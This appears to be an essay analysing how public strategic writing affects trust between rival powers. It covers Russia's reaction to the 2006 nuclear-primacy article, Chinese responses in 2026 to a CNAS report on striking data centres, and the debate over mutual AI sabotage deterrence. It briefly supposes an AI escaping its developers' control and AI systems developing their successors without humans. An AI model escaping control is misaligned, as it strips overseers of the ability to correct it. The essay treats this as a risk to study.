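Alexei Arbatov, who chaired a group advising Russia's Security Council, told American diplomats that the article had dismayed officials there. He knew that its authors were not famous, but said that publication in *Foreign Affairs* gave it the aura of a "semi-official statement". Burns reported that Russian officials and experts understood that the article did not formally represent the American government, but suspected that someone in the government had sponsored it, or at least that influential people there agreed with it.

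The suspicion seems to have been wrong. The magazine's managing editor told The Observer that it was ridiculous to see the article as a deliberate attempt to coerce Russia, and that even the editors had not expected so strong a response. In the Bayesian example, a proposal damaged trust more when readers thought its author might write for officials. In 2006 the magazine's reputation was enough to create that impression, and the ambassador's denial did not remove it.

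Many Russians also looked for a hidden purpose behind the article. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that the strategist Sergei Karaganov suggested it was meant to make Russia waste money on weapons, to strengthen Russian isolationists, or to show China how weak Russia was. The former prime minister Yegor Gaidar feared instead that it would bring Russia and China together, and wrote that anyone wanting to push them into nuclear cooperation could hardly have found a more skilful way. He also worried that the article would weaken Russia's pro-Western liberals.

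The article clearly caused the diplomatic complaints, because the officials who complained named it. It is less certain that it lowered their trust in Washington, because Russia already opposed American missile defence and a provocative article made a convenient grievance. Arbatov said some in the Kremlin saw it as one of a series of attacks, along with "demeaning" references to Russia in the latest National Security Strategy and an accusation that Russia had passed military information to Saddam. The same article might have attracted much less attention in a friendlier year.

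### Whether any weapons programme changed

President Putin responded by insisting that Russia would spend more on weapons and keep its deterrent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II*. But he gave no specifics at a meeting he held on nuclear forces in late March, as Podvig noted in *Russia discusses nuclear weapons* (2006). Putin spoke of keeping the forces at a level of "minimal sufficiency" and supported the treaty banning nuclear tests.

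In April the missile designer Yuri Solomonov announced that Russia's land-based Topol-M missile would carry multiple warheads. Commentators took this as a response to the article. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Puts PR Spin on Its Shrinking Nuclear Arsenal* found little new in the announcement except a reassurance that funding was secure. Russia was still building six to eight Topol-Ms a year, about a quarter of what Arbatov thought it needed to replace its old missiles.

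The new missiles also had older causes. Russian experts told The Christian Science Monitor that Bush's 2001 decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, had made Moscow determined to deploy weapons that could penetrate such defences. The Topol-M predated even that decision, as Russia had been deploying it since 1997.

Lieber and Press later listed several Russian statements as evidence that American capabilities alarmed Moscow. One was Ivanov's suggestion that Russia withdraw from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But in March 2006 a reader of Podvig's blog quoted a news report that Ivanov had already surprised his American counterpart with the idea the year before. Officials who already want to leave a treaty can easily claim to be responding to a recent provocation.

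The article may have had more influence on arguments inside Russia. Vitaly Shlykov, a former military intelligence analyst, said it made Putin look as though he had neglected defence, and predicted that he would now spend whatever was necessary. Arbatov used the article to call for about 30 new missiles a year. But Russia's oil income was rising and would probably have paid for larger military budgets anyway.

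If the article harmed talks between the United States and Russia, the harm was temporary. Dmitri Suslov, a Moscow analyst, said that it had postponed any chance of discussing how to move beyond mutual assured destruction. Four years later, after a change of president in Washington, the two countries signed the New START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

### Why the American denial was unconvincing

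The Pentagon publicly rebutted the article six months later, in the magazine's September/October issue. As *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006) summarises it, an assistant secretary of defence argued that the United States had been cutting its nuclear forces and had long had a policy of not relying on a first strike. A former defence official cited once-secret documents to make a similar case.

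Bruce Blair and Chen Yali agreed that the United States had never deliberately pursued the ability to disarm Russia completely, but their reasons were not very reassuring. Throughout the Cold War, the Pentagon required its commanders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 per cent of Soviet targets, including nuclear forces. American forces could not have done so after absorbing a Soviet attack, so the war plans depended on attacking pre-emptively or launching as soon as warning of a Soviet attack arrived. The plans contained pre-emptive options until at least the late 1980s, so a complete answer to the Russians would have confirmed part of what they feared.

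The denial also did not remove the capability. In *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), Podvig wrote that the drift towards a first-strike capability was not deliberate American policy but was just as real and dangerous.

Officials who know what a text says can calm the reaction to it if they want to. In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists and another research group published a study of American nuclear targeting, and a journalist asked Russia's deputy foreign minister whether American missiles might now be aimed at important economic sites. According to Kristensen's *Russian Foreign Ministry Responds to FAS/NRDC Study*, he replied that he had read the report and that the Russian media had taken the idea out of context. He had little reason to take offence, because the study recommended a smaller role for nuclear weapons and relations were improving that year.

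Chinese commentators mostly dismissed the 2006 articles. Shen Dingli, a nuclear specialist in Shanghai, wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that absolute nuclear supremacy was a fantasy. The arms-control scholar Li Bin published a reply titled "Paper Tiger with Whitened Teeth". China may have been harder to shock because it had always faced much stronger American forces. Tom Sauer, a Belgian political scientist who took part in the 2007 exchange, put China's arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, of which only 30 could reach another continent. He predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap with the United States.

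### Do rivals arm because America does?

*The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), a study from the think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, challenges the belief that American weapons programmes drive rivals to arm. If those programmes have little effect on what rivals build, public statements alone probably have even less. David Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official, not the historian Marc Trachtenberg, and Payne co-wrote "Victory Is Possible".

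The study accepts that rivals take account of one another's forces. It rejects the claims that the United States leads a cycle of action and reaction and that other states would hold back if the United States held back. It reports finding no empirical evidence for the second claim. Many of the former officials interviewed for the study cited Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The study also quotes 1995 research for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviet build-up was so large mainly because a vast defence industry needed steady production.

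This is a serious objection to simple accounts that attribute a decade of Soviet arming to one American decision. But many of the people interviewed had run the programmes that critics blamed, so they had an interest in the answer. At least one episode also counts against the claim about restraint. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and within about a week Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps.

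Some of the research the study quotes supports a more moderate view. The 1995 researchers found that the Soviets responded to "qualitative technological advances" by the United States, even if the number of weapons they built had domestic causes. A 1981 history written for the Pentagon described "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about either action-reaction cycles or Soviet designs. AI that could locate hidden submarines would be a qualitative advance, so the Soviet record gives some reason to expect rivals to respond.

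Where a defence industry largely determines how much a country builds, an alarming foreign text might still affect which programme gets the money.

### Explaining China's nuclear expansion

For years after 2006, Chinese specialists saw no need for a large build-up. In 2005, Sun Xiangli had written in the World Security Institute's *China Security* that China was unlikely to give up its defensive nuclear policy in the foreseeable future. Li Bin and Nie Hongyi later examined the movement of American missile submarines to the Pacific, which shortened flight times and made China's mobile missiles somewhat more vulnerable. According to a summary of their article in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Investigation of China – U.S. Strategic Stability* (2009), they thought China could still protect its ability to retaliate with "relatively low-cost" measures.

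The prediction that China would live with the gap held for over a decade, then failed around 2020. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The long delay makes it unlikely that the 2006 articles set off the expansion, although they may have added to worries that later grew for other reasons.

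In a 2023 article in *International Security*, Henrik Stålhane Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan used Chinese-language writings to explain why China is strengthening its ability to retaliate. In their account, Chinese strategists fear that the United States is becoming more willing to use nuclear weapons first in a regional war, because its advantage in conventional forces is shrinking. The strategists also worry about American missile defences and precision weapons. The three scholars see a security dilemma in which conventional competition makes nuclear competition worse.

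In a 2024 report, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put more weight on politics. He argued that China's leaders had come to see the United States as fundamentally hostile to their country's rise and hoped a larger arsenal would make Washington accept that rise. On this view, they have no precise military requirement in mind, so technical reassurance about missile defence would not be enough to stop the build-up.

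If Hiim and his co-authors are right, the most harmful statements are those that change Chinese estimates of when and how the United States would strike, such as an official nuclear doctrine or a convincing technical paper. If Zhao is right instead, a vague speech about dominating China could do as much harm as a detailed plan, since both suggest hostility. But tariffs, export controls on chips and American support for Taiwan are much stronger signs of hostility than any essay.

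American sceptics doubt that fear explains much of Chinese policy, and they treat Chinese talk of first use much as Russians treated what *Foreign Affairs* published. In July 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign reporters that China might use nuclear weapons if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. That October the commander of China's nuclear forces repeated the official promise never to use them first. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy still dismisses the promise as propaganda that commits China to nothing, and cites threats by Chinese generals as part of its evidence that the armed forces plan for first use.

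## How China has answered American writing about stopping its AI

On 27 August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a report by Jacob Stokes on how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. Eight days later, a Shanghai news site reported that an American think tank was proposing to attack Chinese data centres. Stokes's summary and the press coverage are public, so anyone can compare their wording. Chinese commentators also replied openly, whereas much of what outsiders know about Moscow's reaction to the nuclear-primacy articles comes from a leaked cable. But the commentators may not reflect what their government privately thinks.

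### What Stokes recommended

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent, and asks what each government would then do. He does not predict whether or when it will arrive. In his summary, he doubts much of what advocates of a race take for granted. He writes that a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. He also finds the evidence on China's aims mixed. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

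The summary ends with nine recommendations. Stokes wants the United States to run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions air strikes, so someone who read only those sections might have concluded that journalists had made up that part.

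In the body of the report, Stokes considers what a "laggard state" could do about a rival that is ahead. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), an article for the website Futurism, quotes him as writing that the laggard could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final option was missiles and bombs, which he called "the most dangerous", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He warned that bombing "would cross a major threshold". If the United States were ahead, China would be the laggard, so a Chinese strategist could read the same passage as a list of options against American data centres.

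Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September. He said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. This would give intelligence agencies work to do now, whereas an exercise explores a decision that officials may never face. So the press had a real proposal to report, even if many outlets exaggerated it.

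### From an exercise to an air strike

Most of what followed took its framing from the Hong Kong newspaper's story. Its headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first*, kept the cautious verb "consider", and the Malaysian newspaper The Star used the same headline on its copy of the story (2026). The reporter wrote that the options included preventive strikes before China had developed AGI.

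The Shanghai news site Guancha ran the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, or "'Utterly reckless': American think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres" (观察者网, 2026). The next day Kankan News, a Shanghai video news service, asked a Chinese AI researcher about the story in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (看看新闻, 2026). The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper group, published an editorial in English.

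Outside China, *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), an article on the German technology site WinFuture, called the idea a "crazy proposal". *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, was written by an AI system and does not represent the organisation's official views.

| Version | What it presented Stokes or CNAS as doing | Its word for an early attack |
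|---|---|---|
| CNAS, summary | Recommending an exercise on when and how to intervene | None |
| The Star, headline | Urging the United States to "consider" strikes | None |
| Guancha | "Proposing" an attack in the headline, "openly discussing" one in the text | Preventive |
| Kankan News | "Proposing" strikes | Preventive |
| Global Times | "Openly discussing" strikes | Preemptive |
| OECD | "Proposing" strikes | None |
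| TechRadar, headline | Saying "Bomb Chinese data centers" | None |
| WinFuture, headline | Saying that the United States "should" bomb them | None |

The crudest wording came from British and German technology sites, not from Chinese state media. TechRadar also changed the meaning of the passage on sabotage. Wilkins quoted Stokes on what the United States *could* do if it fell behind, but TechRadar introduced the same quotation as what the country *should* do. Its opening summary called Stokes "a US national security officer", although he had left government years before. A Chinese official who relied on that summary would have thought a serving American officer wanted to bomb China.

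The changes in the Chinese versions were smaller. The phrase "extreme measures" was the Hong Kong reporter's own, but Guancha and the Global Times put it in quotation marks, as if the report had used it. Stokes had also compared how officials learn about AI and nuclear weapons. In an earlier era, he said, policymakers learned how nuclear weapons worked and then reasoned "backwards from the science to the policy implications". Guancha translated "policy implications" with a Chinese phrase that can also mean "policy impact". The Global Times editorial quoted Stokes correctly, but then called his words an admission that "policy impact" had been the aim from the start. This change may have come from translating the Chinese phrase back into English, though it could also have been deliberate.

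In the Hong Kong story, intelligence agencies would find out what they needed to know to *justify* a strike, which Kankan News changed to what they needed to know to *carry one out*. An agency looking for a justification might not find one, so the original wording leaves more room for deciding against an attack.

The Global Times also wrongly calls the attacks that Stokes discussed "preemptive", when they would be preventive. The error does not make the idea sound much worse, because many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack on it is imminent, but far fewer accept preventive war.

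All three Chinese outlets left out Stokes's recommendation for diplomatic channels with China, as did TechRadar. Guancha did mention diplomacy, but in a list of measures for stopping Chinese AGI, which makes it sound like another form of pressure. Chinese readers did learn that Americans disagreed. The words "utterly reckless" in Guancha's headline came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who warned that striking the data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers.

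Describing a study as a proposal could reduce trust. In the Bayesian example, a proposal to disarm China lowered Beijing's confidence in Washington from 0.85 to 0.69. Peaceful governments also want studies of what they might do in a crisis. If a study is therefore twice as likely as a proposal to appear under a peaceful Washington, and equally likely under an aggressive one, Beijing's confidence falls only to 0.82. If Beijing needs a confidence of 0.8 to hold back, it would do so after reading the study but race after reading a headline that called the study a proposal.

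Chinese officials can read the original, and some surely did, so the changes in wording probably affected the public more than the government. But senior officials have little time, and a subordinate's short summary could leave out the same qualifications that a newspaper article would.

### How Stokes's past became evidence

The Global Times found the report's closeness to the US government more worrying than the idea itself. Its editorial pointed out that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later became White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, and that Stokes had also worked in the White House. The newspaper concluded that such ideas might one day pass "through the revolving door into official policy".

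This is a more careful claim than the Russian suspicion in 2006 that someone in the American government had sponsored the nuclear-primacy article. The ideas in Stokes's report could reach the government later if he or a colleague takes another official job, even if nobody commissioned it. Campbell's career shows that people move from CNAS to senior posts. The connection with the government of September 2026 was much weaker, because Stokes had served under President Obama and Donald Trump was now president. Guancha told its readers that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government, but objected that openly discussing such a strike still poisons the atmosphere.

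Western journalists also linked Stokes to the US government. Wilkins and TechRadar called him a former Obama official in their headlines, and The Star's subheading called him a "former White House staffer". Mentioning his old job made the story more newsworthy in English and made the report look more official in Chinese. Disclaimers are therefore unlikely to persuade foreigners that an American analyst's work is private, since editors everywhere have a reason to mention his most impressive former employer.

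Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, made a different complaint to Kankan News. He said that Americans were treating AGI as a weapon to contain, like the atomic bomb, when it would be the foundation of almost all future technology. He compared it to the internet, which nobody would call a weapon. The objection applies even more directly to MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on nuclear deterrence. It is incomplete, because a technology can support an entire economy and also help an army. But it explains why China would find a halt to AI harder to accept than treaties on nuclear weapons, which don't require it to give up any civilian industry.

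### Hu Xijin's counter-proposal

Hu Xijin (2026) wrote the most belligerent reply, *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, an essay published on 4 September. Hu used to edit the Global Times and has a large online following, as World Journal (世界新聞網) notes in its report on the essay, *美智庫提議軍事打擊中國數據中心 胡錫進嗆：應視為宣戰*. He wrote that he was responding as a private citizen because officials in both countries avoid discussing such a showdown in public.

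Hu argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. He also wanted it to fire a conventionally armed intercontinental missile at the United States itself, which he thought affordable at a few hundred million yuan. He called on Chinese think tanks to publish equally blunt proposals, and wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

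He meant all this as deterrence. In his view, the United States might attack if its other methods of holding China back had failed, if it thought it could hit the data centres, and if it expected no retaliation. China has the most influence over the last condition, so he wanted to leave no doubt that it would retaliate. He insisted that he did not want a war and that firm preparation was the best way to avoid one.

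Hu intended his threat to be proportionate, but carrying it out could turn a limited war into a nuclear one. An intercontinental missile looks the same in flight whether its warhead is conventional or nuclear, so Washington might believe that a nuclear attack had begun.

Hu used an American report in a domestic argument for more Chinese nuclear weapons, much as some Americans have used China to argue for more spending on AI. The report only gave him a new occasion to call for a faster nuclear build-up, as he wrote he had done many times before. He cannot set China's military budget, and he quoted a Pentagon forecast that China would pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 anyway.

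Hu's evidence that Washington would use force came mostly from American conduct. He wrote that the United States had used military force to change Venezuela's policy towards China, and had pressured Panama to take canal ports away from a Hong Kong company. Someone who already believed this would find Stokes's report unsurprising. It is hard to say how much less Hu would have distrusted the United States if Stokes had written nothing.

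The Global Times drew a different lesson from the same report, at least in English. Its editorial compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and promised that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed, then said the report showed how urgent international cooperation on AI had become. It also warned Washington about its own think tanks and criticized the American press for ignoring the story. Because the editorial addresses Americans so directly, it is partly an attempt to influence them and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders tell one another.

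The two replies disagree about what China should do, but neither required its writer to change his mind. Guancha likewise ended with what it called China's consistent position, that people should control military AI and nobody should turn technology into a weapon. The case that such American writing harms cooperation would be stronger if Chinese commentators had begun to oppose AI talks they used to support.

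Public anger can still restrict a government later, and Dafoe, Liu and colleagues argued that this is especially true if its leaders have denounced the provocation themselves. Here a newspaper and a retired editor denounced it, which left the leaders freer to negotiate. Beijing could raise the report later if it wanted a reason to leave the talks.

### What the Foreign Ministry was complaining about

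On the day CNAS published the report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered questions about hacking. American authorities had just seized the domains of two platforms that they said Chinese state hackers had used against American infrastructure. According to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, Lin denied this and accused the United States of "pre-positioning" in Chinese infrastructure, which means hiding access inside a network for use in a later attack. He cited an American intrusion into China's National Time Service Center that China's Ministry of State Security had alleged in October 2025.

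The article also quotes an unnamed Chinese security expert on NightEagle, an alleged American hacking group. The expert said the group had attacked Chinese companies since 2023, including makers of large language models, and had expanded its attacks as the Chinese AI industry grew. According to the expert, the group mainly wanted to steal information, not destroy anything. The article offers little evidence that outsiders could check, and the newspaper has an interest in making the accusation.

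If Chinese officials believe these claims, Stokes's plan to steal Chinese AGI would look to them like more of what American hackers were already doing, and the alleged pre-positioning would give Washington a way to sabotage Chinese systems. They would learn little about American cyber operations from the report, though it might still change their view of how far Washington was prepared to go. American officials make similar accusations about Chinese hackers, so they too would have reason to read a Chinese proposal for sabotage as describing what China already does.

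Lin accused Washington of preparing large-scale destructive operations while also asking it to handle cyber risks through "equal-footed dialogue and consultation". The Foreign Ministry evidently does not see preparations for an attack, let alone a think tank's writing about one, as a reason to refuse talks.

### A race that Stokes did not find

Nearly all the headlines were written as if China were trying to reach AGI first, even though Stokes had found only mixed evidence for this. None of the Chinese pieces used his finding to ask why anyone should bomb data centres to stop a project that China may not be pursuing, which would have been a good reply to him.

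Some of the writers may have worked from the Hong Kong story without opening the report. The idea of a race is also flattering to China. Kankan News ended with Peng's explanation that the United States had grown impatient in its AI contest with China, and Hu described China as overtaking the United States in more and more fields. Commentators who want to present American threats as a sign of weakness need China to be a serious competitor, so they have little reason to say it might not be racing.

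Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned against such talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that it could do harm even if no race was under way, because people who think they are racing are less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety. Their argument was conceptual, and they did not measure these effects. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questions whether the race to superintelligence is as real as people say.

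The reception of Stokes's report suggests how the story of an AI race can survive contrary evidence. Stokes expressed doubt about the race, but journalists in several countries wrote about his work as if there were one. Commentators in each country could then quote those in the others as confirmation. The same thing happened in Washington in 2024, when a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI on little evidence that China had such a project.

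Calling AI development a race does not necessarily change what governments build. In GovAI's 2019 experiment, none of the articles about an AI race had much effect on Americans' support for working with China. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to develop better models, and would develop them however Americans described the competition.

### Data centres that missiles had already hit

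Stokes's most dangerous option had become less hypothetical a few months earlier, in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. TechRadar reports that the attack knocked some American military capabilities offline.

Iran's attacks showed that a state would treat a private company's computers as a military target and that ordinary weapons could reach them. They showed much less about an attack on Chinese AI, because Iran was already fighting and hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data centre in China would start a conflict with a nuclear power over something its AI might do later.

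Iran's attacks more closely resemble part of Hu's plan. Hu wanted China to hit American data centres elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific, and Iran had hit American-owned data centres in nearby countries. Governments that host American data centres could therefore have more to fear from a conflict over AI than much of the American debate suggests. They might reasonably ask for a say in rules against attacking data centres.

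Iran's missile attacks also make it harder to detect any effect of American writing on China. If China moves its data centres inland or surrounds them with air defences in 2027, a Chinese engineer could cite the attacks as the reason without having heard of Stokes. Damaged buildings would also justify the cost more easily than an American report would.

### Three weeks later, an agreement to talk

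Stokes notes in his introduction that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. He did not expect a breakthrough when the two sides met in Washington in September. At the online event, he said the best case was for both sides to find the talks "constructive".

On 25 September, after another meeting between the two presidents, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments planned another exchange by November. The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

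The announcement came about three weeks after the Global Times compared talk of strikes to terrorism and Hu called for missiles aimed at the United States. It is good evidence that one such report, or the angry coverage of it, is not enough to stop governments from negotiating. A prediction of Chinese policy in September based on those two texts alone would have been badly wrong.

But the agreement doesn't show that the report did no harm. The presidents had ordered the talks three months before the report appeared, and officials on both sides had probably prepared much of the outcome by early September. It is unclear from the announcement whether Beijing would have accepted more if Americans had not been discussing strikes, or whether it agreed partly because the discussion frightened it.

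As of September 2026, the American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue but not inspections. The dialogue tests only the easiest kind of cooperation, because two governments can warn each other about an AI that has escaped control without revealing where their data centres are or trusting each other's motives. Inspections would require much more of them. American writing about strikes is most likely to harm cooperation on inspections, because it gives China a reason to hide its data centres.

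### What would count as an effect

As the Russian complaints of 2006 suggest, Chinese diplomats would show that their government took Stokes's report seriously if they raised it in the AI talks. But outsiders might not learn of this for years, so public silence would not mean that no Chinese official had complained.

Several other changes would be easier to observe, but each needs a comparison that allows for other causes:

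| What China might do | Why it could mislead | What would be more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Protect or disperse its data centres | Iran's attacks gave every country a reason | China protects sites for training its most advanced models much more than ordinary commercial ones |
| Build more nuclear warheads | The Pentagon already expected more than 1,000 by 2030 | Growth well above earlier forecasts, with official documents that mention threats to AI |
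| Refuse to disclose computing capacity | It has commercial and military secrets to protect | Negotiators withdraw an earlier offer and cite American strike proposals |
| Start a state project to build AGI | Progress in AI makes such projects more attractive everywhere | Internal records in which officials justify it by fear of an American attack |

The comparison between data centres is the most useful, because outsiders could make some of it with satellite images. If China fears attacks like Iran's on commercial cloud facilities, it should protect its large commercial centres too. If it fears the attacks Stokes described, it should concentrate its protection on the few places that could train AGI. The comparison still would not show which American text caused the fear, or whether Chinese planners worked out the danger for themselves.

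Chinese experts' writing might reveal a change earlier. Hu has called for think tanks to answer CNAS in kind, so researchers could look for detailed Chinese plans to strike American data centres. If several such plans appeared and cited Stokes, they would show that American proposals had prompted Chinese ones. American analysts could then quote the Chinese plans in support of their own.

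## Whether to state the threat: deterrence, restraint and resilience

Stokes considered attacks on Chinese AI projects without urging the United States to carry them out, and Chinese commentators still responded angrily. Supporters of MAIM want governments to go further and tell one another in advance what would make them attack. Other writers want the United States to promise restraint, or to protect its AI industry so well that it has less need to threaten anyone. Chinese officials would treat any of these positions as a sign of American plans, so each should be judged partly by how their fears would change if Washington stated it openly.

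### Why MAIM needs an audience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will sabotage the project before the rival finishes. It will do so because the rival could overpower everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system could endanger every country if the rival loses control.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the threat of sabotage could deter rivals. It says that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. A rival that expects sabotage has little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence.

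Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether mutual sabotage was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter on their article, who appears to be one of the original authors, replied that it is both. The prediction is that states have the means and the motive to cripple a rival's project. The recommendation is that states should keep their own projects exposed to sabotage, even as the technology changes. The prediction could come true even if nobody published it, but states can follow the recommendation only if they discuss it with one another.

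Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge" for the threat to deter, so they want governments to spell out an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Openness might also keep a small attack from starting a war. Suppose Chinese engineers discover that malware has ruined a training run. If Washington has said that it would sabotage any project that left AI research entirely to AI, Beijing can work out why the attack happened and how to avoid another. Without such a warning, Beijing might mistake the malware for the start of an attack on its armed forces.

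Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American analysts do. If they are right, Beijing learned little from the paper. But common knowledge requires each government to know that the other understands the threat and means to act on it. A paper written outside government can't establish that, because readers cannot tell whether any government agrees with it. Hendrycks and Khoja need officials to make the threat, which would make it declaratory policy.

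Officials who made the threat would also have to convince the rival that superintelligence is worth fighting over. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, including making China more aware of the dangers of racing and more worried about them. If this effort also spread the belief that AGI will be decisive, it could encourage the attacks that MAIM aims to make unnecessary.

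Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to prove correct as a prediction. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that Washington will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show where public statements could matter. An American promise of severe retaliation would make Chinese attacks less likely, while a credible Chinese warning would make Washington more likely to back down.

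### Red lines that neither side can see

A government that threatens to attack at a certain point needs to know when the rival has reached it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it would:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors.
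- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are harder to watch than one central project.
- A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to get there first, so monitoring is hard to distinguish from theft.

The article describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They might then order sabotage and start a conflict over a threat that did not exist. But missing a real breakthrough could leave the United States at China's mercy, so frightened officials would be tempted to act on weak evidence. Chinese officials who knew this might attack first.

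Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a similar objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In his February 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes their warning that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this some support. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. A stated threat adds no danger in that game, but in an assurance game it could end the trust that restraint depends on.

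They also deny that MAIM lacks a red line, and propose one at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation with no human involvement. They write that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave rivals time to respond. They admit that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but argue that some ambiguity can deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

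The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a government that blacks out another country's power grid knows that it is attacking. AI companies automate their research gradually and for commercial reasons, so a company could cross the line without its government noticing or intending a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest regular talks, which might reduce the uncertainty, but the two governments would need to agree on what counts as human involvement and how to check it.

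### What the threatened state would do

Even a clear threat may not be credible. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. A state planning sabotage also has to fear retaliation. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from carrying out its threat.

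Rehman and his co-authors also found that the threat may fail to deter, because a state loses its AI project whether it gives in or ignores the threat and is attacked. If a finished project is worth 10 to the state building it and sabotage would succeed four times in five, carrying on is worth 2 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state carries on. The threat deters only if being sabotaged leaves the state at least 2.5 worse off than stopping voluntarily. Wasted hardware might be a big enough loss, and a wider war certainly would be, but the threat becomes less believable the more it depends on a wider war.

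Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps going. If other states specifically threaten the riskiest methods, the rival may choose safer ones. Protecting its data centres will also take money that it could have spent on research. And if it does protect them while ignoring demands for transparency and several rounds of minor sabotage, the other states will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions".

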